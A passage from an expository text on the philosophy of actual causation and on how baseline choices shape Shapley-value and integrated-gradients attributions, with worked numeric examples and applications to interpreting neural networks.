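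Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of others plus an error term. The title refers to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Goodman asked why "green" should be a better basis for prediction than "grue". Eberhardt asks the same kind of question about causal variables, and examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, helps answer it. Rotating a transformer's residual stream is also a translation in this sense.

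### Keeping logically related variables apart

Each salary model is sound, but combining them creates a problem. If a modeller includes X, Y and D together and treats D = Y − X as a structural equation, the 2015 definition allows Y to be held at its actual value, 35, while X changes from 30 to 28. D then becomes 7. A starting salary of 30 therefore counts as an actual cause of the raise being 5, although the employee would have received the same raise on any starting salary.

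Treating a definition as a causal process is a mistake that permits nonsensical interventions, such as setting the starting salary to 28, the current salary to 35 and the raise to 5. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point with an example in which Martha says "hello" loudly. If one variable represents whether she says "hello" and another represents whether she says it loudly, the model includes an intervention in which she says it loudly without saying it. Lewis had used a special rule to exclude logically related events from his theory of causation. In a structural model, this rule has a practical justification, because every combination of values has to describe something that could happen.

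The values of a single variable must be mutually exclusive. If two people throw rocks, one variable for "whose rock hits" would wrongly rule out the case in which both hit, so each rock needs its own variable.

These rules can be hard to apply. In a much-discussed example, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right one. The tracks rejoin before the station, so the train arrives either way. If the switch and the arrival are the only variables, throwing the switch is not a cause of the arrival. Adding variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track" would let a modeller put the train on both at once. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer variables for whether each track is blocked, which can vary independently. But throwing the switch then becomes a cause under the 2005 definition, because the arrival would have depended on the switch if the right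 track had been blocked. Under the 2015 definition, it becomes part of a cause.

### Can a choice of variables be justified?

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road while a psychologist blames the driver's recent break-up, and a suitable choice of variables can support either claim. But they don't consider all choices equally good. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to defend the model behind the claim, and opposing counsel must know which objections to the model are fair.

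One fair criticism of a causal model is that it misdescribes the effects of interventions. Suppose a camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. If a single variable F stands for a fire in either month, and C for the camping trip, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which no values satisfy. Using separate variables for fires in May and June removes the contradiction. Another fair criticism is that the model's causal claims change as the modeller adds detail. If they stop changing after a certain point, that is a strong reason to accept the model at that point. Both tests rule out bad models, but neither is meant to leave only one.

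The philosopher James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing better variables. In his interventionist theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in some background circumstances, and anything with at least two possible values can be a variable. This allows a huge number of causes, so criteria are needed to choose among them. Some apply to one variable at a time, such as the rule that its values must be mutually exclusive. Others concern how variables relate, such as whether a causal relation is stable, meaning that it would hold under many changes in background conditions.

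Woodward's proportionality criterion requires changes in the cause to correspond to changes in the effect, so that the cause includes everything that matters to the effect and no irrelevant detail. In the standard example, from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Woodward holds that "the chip was red" explains the pecking better than "the chip was scarlet", since any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

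### Testing the proportionality criterion

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the criterion does not produce this result. "Scarlet" meets the criterion less well than "red" only if the alternative to scarlet is every other colour. A variable with the values scarlet and cyan meets it perfectly, because changing the chip from one to the other always changes whether the pigeon pecks.

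The obvious fix, requiring the values to be exhaustive, excludes scarlet and cyan but favors variables that are too broad to explain the effect. Exhaustive values cover all the ways the effect could come about, and a pigeon might also peck because someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with an electrode. The best variable under this requirement therefore has the values "red chip, food, tickling or electrode" and "none of these", which no scientist would accept as an explanation of why this pigeon pecked.

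| Values of the cause variable | Does every change of value change the pecking? | Are the values exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|
| every shade separately | no: taupe to cyan has no effect | for colours |
| scarlet / cyan | yes | no |
| red / not red | yes | for colours |
| red, food, tickling or electrode / none of these | yes | for all the causes listed |

Franklin-Hall then argues that stability does not favour the simpler explanation, because a modeller can write background conditions into the variable itself. Red chips make the pigeon peck only if there is light and its optic nerve is intact. The long list of causes needs the background conditions for every item on it, so it is less stable until those conditions are written in ("red chip in good light with an intact nerve, or food with enough air to carry the smell", and so on). After that, no change in the background can upset the relation,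 and the most unwieldy variable satisfies every criterion.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends proportionality by requiring a variable's values to exhaust only the possibilities under consideration. If the chip could be any colour, a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan is not exhaustive, so it is unacceptable. If the chip comes from a factory that makes only those two colours, the variable is acceptable, and it is true that the pigeon would not have pecked had the chip not been scarlet. McDonald also restricts each variable to one type of property of one object. Colour and tickling then belong to different variables, which rules out the long list that combines them.

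This handles scarlet and cyan well but the list less well, because someone still has to decide what counts as one type of property, and a theory that accepts anything with two values gives no rule for that. Other critics reject proportionality as a condition on causes altogether. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* calls it a "bug" in theories that require it. Socrates would also have died if he had eaten the hemlock, so a strict reading of proportionality seems to imply that drinking it did not kill him. McDonald replies that people who say drinking it killed him are assuming that he might have taken the poison only by drinking it.

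Activation patching often compares only two values, like comparing scarlet with cyan. A researcher may replace an attention head's activation with the one it has on another prompt and find that the model's answer changes. That comparison alone cannot show whether the head responds to something narrow, like scarlet, or broad, like red. To apply McDonald's requirement, the researcher would have to specify which inputs are possible and test a good range of them.

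Franklin-Hall thinks that interventionists need a further limit on variables, and she considers two. The first, from metaphysics, would allow only "natural" properties. She is wary of this because philosophers would probably take their list of natural properties from the variables scientists already use. The second, suggested by the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already manipulate. This would account for why psychology often explains behaviour better than neurophysiology does, since it is easier to talk to someone than to alter their neurons. In an artificial network this preference rules out very little, because a researcher can set a single neuron, a whole layer or an arbitrary mixture of activations with about equal ease.

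## Defaults and contrasts in causal judgments

Two stories can have the same variables and equations, yet people's causal judgments may match a definition of causation in one story but not in the other. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an example that Hitchcock adapted from Hiddleston. An assassin intends to poison a victim's coffee but changes her mind at the last minute. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee that would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people say the antidote did not cause him to survive.

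### The antidote and the forest fire

Let Antidote be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and NoPoison be 1 if the assassin holds back. The equation is

Survival = max(Antidote, NoPoison)

and all three variables are 1. Under the 2005 definition, we can put NoPoison in W and set it to 0. The victim then dies without the antidote and lives with it, and he still lives if NoPoison returns to 1. Both halves of AC2 hold, so the antidote is a cause of his survival. Under the 2015 definition it is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

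A forest fire that either lightning or a match could start has an equation of the same form, Fire = max(Lightning, Match), and in that case it seems right to count both as causes. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values has to treat the antidote and the match alike. Either the intuition about one of them is wrong, or the model needs something beyond equations and values.

### Ranking worlds by normality

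Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ranking of worlds, like the one Halpern used to limit the effects of adding variables. A world assigns a value to each variable, whether or not the values fit the equations. In the version in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, one world is usually more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other.

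A witness is the world in which changing the suspected cause, under the chosen contingency, removes the outcome. It counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. In the actual world the coffee contains an antidote and no poison, while in the witness it contains poison and no antidote. People seldom put either in coffee, so each world has one unusual ingredient and the two are incomparable in normality. The antidote is therefore not a cause of survival. The absence of poison has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, a result that *Graded Causation and Defaults* accepts as not especially counterintuitive.

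This result depends on allowing worlds to be incomparable. In their earlier paper, Halpern and Hitchcock gave each world a number: 0 for coffee with neither ingredient, 1 for coffee with one, and 2 for coffee with both. They wrote that the witness was less normal than the actual world, but by these numbers the two tie at 1. Because the rule allows ties, the antidote would still be a cause.

Halpern asks whether we would judge differently in a world where poisoning was frequent or accepted. If poison were typical and antidotes were not, the witness would be more normal than the actual world, and the antidote would count as a cause of survival even on a day when nobody poisoned the coffee. That seems wrong, because the antidote would have had nothing to neutralise.

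### Causes by degree

Normality better explains why people pick out one cause among several. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, subjects read about a philosophy department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects professors to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none to write down an important message. Both acts pass the but-for test, because the problem would not have arisen if either person had left a pen. On a scale from −3 to 3, subjects gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem, but on average they disagreed that the assistant caused it.

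Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and added a version in which professors could take pens too:

| | Professor caused it | Assistant caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Professor breaks the rule | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Professor may take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The effect was weaker this time, and 4.05 is barely above the midpoint. But the assistant's rating rose by about a point when the professor's act became permissible, even though the assistant did the same thing in both cases.

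*Graded Causation and Defaults* accounts for this by ranking causes according to their most normal witness. The professor's witness is a world in which she obeys the rule and the assistant takes a pen. In the assistant's witness, the assistant takes no pen and the professor breaks the rule. The professor's witness is more normal, so she is the better cause. Similarly, people say a match caused a fire and leave out the oxygen, because a world without oxygen is so abnormal. They might well blame the oxygen for a fire in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none.

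The grading also explains why remote causes seem weaker. In an Irish case, *Regina v. Faulkner*, a lit match ignited a cask of rum, the ship burned, Lloyd's lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court ruled that lighting the match was not a cause of his death. The suicide depended on the match only because there was rum nearby, more flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy and an unstable executive. Its dependence on the financial loss required only that the executive be unstable, so the loss has a more normal witness and is the better cause.

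A ranking gives the modeller another way to get a preferred answer. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that anyone can make a causal claim false by ranking the actual world above every possible witness, but they reply that a ranking, like a choice of variables, is open to rational criticism. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, objects that rankings predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, adds that if an office rule about pens helps determine what caused what, causation is no longer independent of what people think. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this for actual causation, which they regard as a judgment people make after the fact to assign responsibility.

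### Can a better model replace defaults?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that the antidote case needs a better model and not a ranking. Halpern describes one, with an added variable for whether a chemical reaction neutralises any poison:

Neutralised = min(Antidote, 1 − NoPoison)
Survival = max(NoPoison, Neutralised)

There was no poison, so Neutralised is 0. Survival depends on the antidote only if we set NoPoison to 0. AC2(b) then requires the victim to survive when he gets the antidote and we return Neutralised to its actual value of 0. He dies in that case, so the antidote is not a cause. These are the rock-throwing equations with Suzy's throw and hit merged into one variable. The absence of poison takes Suzy's place and the antidote takes Billy's.

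| Event | 2005 definition | With a normality ranking | With Neutralised added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodyguard adds antidote | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Assassin adds no poison | cause | not a cause | cause |

The last column seems the most natural, and it stays the same however common poisoning is. The extra variable would not work equally well on the forest fire, because the two stories differ in a physical fact that the smaller model left out. A match can set wood alight whether or not lightning strikes, but an antidote can't neutralise poison that isn't there.

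Knowing which facts to include is harder. Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to capture the "essential structure" of a situation, but McDonald objects that they do not explain what makes structure essential. She proposes that a model may omit a variable that would only replace another in an equation, but must include one that the equation needs alongside the other. If Suzy alone throws a rock at a window, a variable for whether the rock hits would replace her throw in the equation for the window, because the throw matters only through the hit. A modeller can therefore safely omit that variable. The model must include Neutralised, however, because the equation for survival needs both it and NoPoison.

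The rule requires a causal model of a transformer to include many variables. An attention head can affect the output both directly and through later heads. Each of those later heads is then a variable of the second kind, so a causal model that leaves any of them out breaks the rule.

Halpern thinks that normality is still needed. He proved that extra variables can replace the 2005 amendment, but there is no similar proof for normality, and the pen experiment shows why one is unlikely. If the added variables preserve every relation between the old ones, anything that passed the but-for test still passes it. So adding them could not stop the assistant's act from being a cause, or make it a lesser cause than the professor's. Defenders of the better-model view can answer that both acts are causes and that the subjects were judging blame. Lewis similarly held that an event has many causes and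 that we mention the ones that matter to the conversation.

In another of Hitchcock's examples, two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. One adds poison only after the other has added an antidote. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, because it brought about the threat it removed. But if we hold the poison at its actual value and take away the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions, and adding the variable Neutralised does not change this. A ranking can exclude the antidote as a cause if the modeller treats poison without an antidote as sufficiently abnormal.

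### Contrastive causation

Some disagreements about causes arise because a causal claim doesn't say what the cause is being compared with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Suzy steals a coconut cake from a shop, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Whether the theft made her ill depends on the alternative. She would have been well if she had left empty-handed or stolen a Bath bun, but just as ill if she had paid for the cake.

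The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causation relates four things, in the form "C rather than C\* causes E rather than E\*". For example, stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed caused Suzy to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. Both claims are true in any context, and the context only determines which contrast someone means by "the theft made her ill". Other versions of the theory add a contrast only to the cause or only to the effect.

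A causal claim can also have several alternatives at once. In *Causation and contrast classes*, Northcott (2008) lets the contrasts C\* and E\* be sets, and concludes that causation is well defined only if all members of C\* are suitably related to members of E\*, or none are. If C\* contains both buying the cake and leaving empty-handed, the question of whether the theft made Suzy ill has no single answer.

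Stating contrasts does not settle the antidote case, because the forest fire gives the same result. Adding the antidote rather than nothing made no difference to the victim, and given the lightning, dropping the match rather than keeping it made no difference to the forest. To distinguish the two cases, we also need to know what else the comparison holds fixed.

### Some alternative, one alternative or an average

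The Halpern-Pearl definitions accept any alternative value that changes the outcome. An attribution method, which scores how much each input or component contributed to an output, either fixes one alternative or averages over several. Suppose that a variable has the actual value x, that f gives the output for each value it might have, and that everything else upstream stays as it was. The three approaches are:

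- **some alternative:** is there an x′ for which f(x′) is a different outcome from f(x)?
- **a fixed baseline x\*:** f(x) − f(x\*)
- **an average:** f(x) − Σ p(x′) f(x′), where p(x′) is the weight given to each alternative

Neuron b in the two-layer network shows how much these can differ. With neuron a at its actual value of 3, the right answer's lead is 6 − max(0, b − 3), which is 5 at b's actual value of 4. On the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, b would be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

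| Replacement for b = 4 | Lead after replacement | Contribution of b = 4 to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 5, the mean of the six values | 4 | +1 |
| 10 | −1 | +6 |
| each of the six values in turn, averaging the leads | 3.33 | +1.67 |

In the first row, b slightly hurt the right answer, and in the others it helped. Of the six values, only 10 makes the wrong answer win, but that is enough for b = 4 to count as an actual cause under the definitions. The average can still be computed, even though by Northcott's condition it is not well defined whether b = 4 rather than the other values caused the win.

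If replacing a variable's value with a baseline changes the model's answer, the variable is an actual cause of that answer, unless a normality ranking excludes the comparison. If the answer stays the same, a different baseline might still change it. When contributions are averaged over several baselines, a nonzero average means that at least one of them changed the output metric, but an average of zero can mean that large positive and negative effects cancelled out.

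Lewis's last theory of causation, from 2000, considers a range of alternatives to an event, rather than just one or all of them. One event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. Slightly altering Suzy's throw changes how the bottle shatters, while slightly altering Billy's does not. But if Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first, so the theory needs a measure of which alterations are too distant. Changing neuron b's value from 4 to 3 or 5 changes the lead by one point, but the answer changes only if the value exceeds 9.

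### Three senses of a baseline

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and a default can also be what we assume when we know nothing more. A baseline can correspond to any of these three, which are easy to confuse. In the pen story, professors regularly took pens, so Professor Smith's act was typical, but it broke the department's rule. Subjects' causal judgments followed the rule. Not knowing whether she took a pen is a third case, because it leaves both possibilities open.

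A statistically typical baseline for neuron b would be 5, its mean over the six inputs, though the researcher chooses which inputs to include. A normative baseline would be the value b should have had, which makes sense only if there is a standard for what the neuron should do. Someone repairing a wrong answer might take that standard from a similar input that the network handles correctly.

A baseline that represents the absence of information is harder to find. Since b = 2x, setting b to 0 gives it the value it has when the input is 0, and the next layer processes that value like any other. Giving b its value from a randomly chosen input removes its information about the actual input, but the result is then an average over many alternatives and depends on which inputs the researcher draws from.

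## Baselines in Shapley values and integrated gradients

Most predictions depend on many inputs, so a method for explaining them must divide the credit among those inputs. Shapley values and integrated gradients are two of the best-known ways to do this. Both need a baseline to score a model's input features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record.

### The Shapley formula

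The economist Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to share out what a group earns together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. In machine learning, features take the place of employees. If a model has n features, the credit for feature i is

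φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v gives the model's output when only the features in S are known.

Suppose we reveal the features one at a time, in random order. Then φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

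Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none known.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal credit if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect.
- **Dummy:** a feature gets no credit if adding it never changes the value.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under the two.

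Most models can't run with an input missing, so the simplest solution is to fill in each missing feature from a baseline input. Take the model f = x₁ × x₂ and the input (2, 3), which gives an output of 6. At the baseline (1, 0), the output is 1 × 0 = 0. If we reveal x₁ first, the output stays at 2 × 0 = 0, and revealing x₂ then raises it to 6. If we reveal x₂ first, the output rises to 1 × 3 = 3, and x₁ adds the other 3. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ contributes 1.5 and x₂ contributes 4.5.

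| Baseline | Neither known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The model gives 0 for all three baselines, so the attributions in each row sum to 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to show that two attributions can disagree and both be correct. Each explains the difference between the input and its own baseline.

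### Integrated gradients and the missing black pixels

With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ gets no credit, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Its baseline and actual values are both 2, so revealing it changes nothing, whether before or after x₂. In any model, a feature that equals its baseline gets no credit.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, has the same property. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

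φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature i at each point between them. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that the derivative at the input alone would not be enough, because a network that is already confident may hardly react to a small change in a pixel it depends on heavily.

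Like Shapley values, the credits from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′). The two methods agree for all three baselines in the product example, but they can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For f = x₁ × x₂² at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Shapley values give 9 to each variable, while integrated gradients gives 6 to x₁ and 12 to x₂.

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any feature that equals its baseline, so integrated gradients gives that feature zero attribution. A common baseline in image classification was an all-black image, which gives black pixels zero attribution. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, an image classifier, it did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. A white baseline would give white pixels zero attribution.

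They also give a medical example, in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction of high risk. Giving a feature no credit at its baseline makes sense if the baseline represents missing information, but a blood sugar reading of 0 is very informative.

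### Single baselines and the meaning of zero

Credits computed from a single baseline explain why the model's output for an input differs from its output for that baseline. This is useful when there is an obvious baseline, such as the same patient's record from last year. An all-zero baseline is often a poor choice because the meaning of zero can depend on how someone coded the data.

Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts from height, weight and gender, applied to one man. With a zero baseline, his gender gets no credit if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1. The model's predictions are the same under both codings, but the baseline's gender is male under the first and female under the second.

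Other single baselines also have problems. Sturmfels and colleagues tried the image furthest from the original in pixel values, which avoids hiding any colour but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it gives more credit to fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. A random image can match the original at some pixels by chance, and those pixels get no credit. Averaging over many random images reduces this problem.

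### Averaging over many baselines

When we average over a set of baselines D, the value function is the average output with the missing features filled in from each baseline in turn. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these values with fixed weights, so averaging first gives the same result as averaging last:

φᵢ(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ φᵢ(b), summed over the baselines b in D

An attribution against a distribution of baselines is the average of the attributions against single baselines, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, and Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove. SHAP is a popular method and software library for estimating Shapley values.

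Using the mean of the baselines as a single baseline takes less computation than averaging the credits from each one, but it usually gives a different answer, as it did for neuron b. Suppose the two baselines for the product model are (0, 0) and (4, 6). At the input (2, 3), the first gives credits of (3, 3) and the second gives (−9, −9), for an average of (−3, −3). The mean of the two baselines is (2, 3), which is the input itself, so it gives credits of (0, 0).

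Linear models are the exception, because averaging a feature's credit over the baselines gives the same result as using the mean baseline. If f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, revealing feature i changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whatever the other features are, and this averages to βᵢ(xᵢ − mean of bᵢ). Using the mean also solves the coding problem in Chen, Covert and colleagues' example. Swapping 0 and 1 reverses the sign of both the gender coefficient and the man's difference from the mean, so his credit stays the same.

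In other models, using a mean baseline compares the input with an average input that may not exist. The mean of a gender variable can be half male and half female, and an average photograph is mostly a blur. Parts of an image that resemble the average get little credit, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. An early version of DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, used the mean input as its baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee changed the method to compute attributions with many baselines and average the results.

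Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared two choices of baseline on a network that classifies small photographs with 75.56% accuracy. A black baseline gave dark pixels little credit, even though they were common in the photographs. Averaging over 1,000 random training images gave them much more. They judged the second result "more sensible" partly by eye, which is weak evidence about what the network used. The black baseline's bias against dark pixels follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on that judgement.

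### Choosing a population

Credits against a distribution explain how a model's output for one input differs from its average output for a population, so the choice of population matters. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a network on a US health survey to predict whether people would die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. Compared with everyone in the survey, his age and sex mattered a lot. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his age mattered less, while his physical activity mattered much more, because older people are less active on average.

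Both explanations are correct, but a doctor would probably find the second more useful, because the man can't change his age or sex. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend grouping people by such features and using each person's group as the baseline distribution. Someone still has to decide which features define the groups. Sturmfels and colleagues similarly ask whether replacing a baseline with a distribution only postpones the problem.

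Averaging over baselines also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of baselines. It fills in missing features independently of the known ones, so it can create unrealistic inputs when features are correlated.

Herren and colleagues measured how much the distribution can matter. They used four functions of three features, always explained the input (1, 1, 1), and compared four kinds of baseline. Two of the functions were

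g = −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃
h = −2 sin(x₁) + 1.5 × abs(x₂) + 0.125x₃²

where abs(x₂) is x₂ without its sign. The credits for x₁, x₂ and x₃, in that order, were:

| Baseline | Credits for g | Credits for h |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −1.68, 1.50, 0.12 |
| Independent features, centred on 0 | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −1.68, 0.31, 0.00 |
| Correlated features, centred on 0 | −0.39, −0.03, 0.41 | −0.78, −0.48, −0.13 |
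| Independent features, close to the input | 0, 0, 0 | −0.05, 0.00, −0.01 |

The first two rows agree for g because g is linear and the single point is the mean of the distribution. They disagree about x₂ in h because abs(x₂) is 0 at the single point but averages about 0.8 over the distribution, where x₂ is usually some distance from 0. Increasing abs(x₂) to 1 therefore adds an average of only about 0.3 to the output under the distribution, compared with 1.5 from the single point.

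In the last row, there is almost no credit to distribute because the distribution is centred on the input. In the third row, knowing one feature changes what we expect the others to be, and x₂ gets negative credit in h. Herren and colleagues consider each of the four baselines reasonable in some circumstances but "far from interchangeable".

### Baselines with a neutral output

Another approach is to choose the baseline by the model's output. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) does this for models used in yes-or-no decisions, such as predicting whether a credit card customer will default. If the decision changes at a predicted probability of 0.5, the baseline is an input for which the model outputs 0.5. The credits then measure how much each feature pushed the customer's prediction above or below that threshold.

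Many inputs can have the same neutral output, however. If the product model's threshold is 4, the baselines (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) are all neutral. At the input (2, 3), they give very different credits:

| Neutral baseline | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | −4 | 6 |

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice of baseline by requiring every feature to be equally far along its own range. In a single-layer network, they set each feature that raises the output to percentile p of its distribution and each feature that lowers it to percentile 100 − p. They then search for a p that gives the neutral output. For deeper networks, they repeat the search backwards through the layers, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

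They tested the method on 100 artificial datasets and on credit card records, against four other kinds of baseline. In one test, they replaced the features with the most credit by their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. Averaging over the data did best on the artificial datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card records. In another test, the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as they removed features only when they used the neutral baseline. This result was almost guaranteed, because they measured confidence as the distance between the model's output and 0.5, and chose the neutral baseline to give an output of 0.5.

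### Replacing words with uninformative ones

Even when a baseline as a whole gives a neutral output, a single replacement can push the output in one direction. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which the language model BERT classifies as negative. The method measures the effect of "plot" by comparing sentences that contain it with sentences in which another word replaces it. BERT gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gives "practice is fun but brief" 51%. In this comparison, "plot" seems to make the review much less negative, mainly because "practice" makes it more negative.

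Lu's remedy is to give more weight to replacement words that leave the model uncertain about the label. The experiments covered two language models and five text datasets, with replacement words drawn either at random from the data or to fit the rest of the sentence. To score a ranking of words, Lu replaced the top-ranked ones with padding (a blank token) and measured the change in the log probability of the model's original answer. A larger fall means a better ranking. With BERT, 100 samples per estimate and the top 20% of words replaced, the changes were:

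| Dataset | Random | Random, reweighted | Fitted to sentence | Fitted, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | −2.63 | −3.92 | −2.26 | −3.19 |
| Spoken requests (SNIPS) | −1.19 | −1.70 | −1.13 | −1.58 |
| Newsgroup posts (20Newsgroup) | −2.50 | −4.10 | −2.70 | −3.25 |

Reweighting helped in every case, by far more than the variation between runs. The better of the two original methods varied by dataset. But the weight applies only to the output without the word, so the reweighted scores are no longer Shapley values. A word that made no difference would still get a positive score whenever the weight was below 1, which breaks the dummy axiom. Lu's tests would not detect this because they check how well the scores rank words.

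Human judgement is hard to use as a check on these methods. On the film reviews, a researcher's ranking of the words correlated with the four methods' rankings at only 0.10 to 0.23. But the human rankings did no better than the methods' rankings in Lu's tests, so people may expect the model to use words other than the ones it uses.

### Tests that need a baseline themselves

One way to compare baselines is to remove the features given the most credit and measure how far the output falls. The result can depend on what replaces those features. Sturmfels and colleagues found that a blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, and they reached no conclusion about which baseline was best.

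In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied this test, known as deletion, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. They found that the ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, and proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that rank features by this product do best, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Adding random noise to a feature changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so methods that use only the weights do best.

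Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced images less like the network's training images. A low score could then mean that the test had removed something important, or just that the image was unusual. Replacements that look empty to people are often not empty to a network. Given an image containing only the replacement, the networks still confidently named an object in most cases. Realistic replacements can also fail to remove the relevant information. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator may fill the removed background with snow again.

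Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each network, an image that brings the activations just before its last layer as close to zero as possible. These baselines removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to normal images. Such a baseline comes closer than a black image to representing no information, but it assumes that zero activation means no information. Researchers who ablate components inside networks dispute this assumption.

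### Can the Shapley axioms settle the baseline?

Shapley's uniqueness proof applies once someone has chosen a value function. The baseline is part of the value function, so each baseline determines one set of credits, and every such set satisfies the axioms. In the product example, a baseline of (b, 0) gives x₁ a credit of 1.5 × (2 − b) and gives x₂ the rest of the 6. With b = −2, x₁ gets all 6. By varying b, we can divide the credit however we like without breaking an axiom.

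The symmetry axiom allows all of these baselines, even though the model treats x₁ and x₂ alike. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that the axioms apply to the value function and not directly to the model. At the input (3, 3) with the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 6, although the two features have the same value and play the same part in the model. The axiom does not require equal credit here because revealing x₁ changes a 1 to a 3, while revealing x₂ changes a 0 to a 3.

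Extra axioms narrow the choice of baseline only a little. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, included one that gives no credit to a feature equal to its baseline, but that axiom takes the baseline as given. Requiring credits to stay the same when someone recodes the data would rule out always using zero, but it would still allow the mean of any population or any real person as the baseline.

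Herren and colleagues conclude that the role of the baseline "dashes any hope" of settling which Shapley values to use. They are right if we have only the axioms to go on. But the purpose of an explanation can rule out many more baselines than the axioms do. For example, a doctor may want to compare a patient with other older men. Once the doctor chooses that baseline, the axioms determine how to divide the credit.

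## Correlated, duplicated and divided input features

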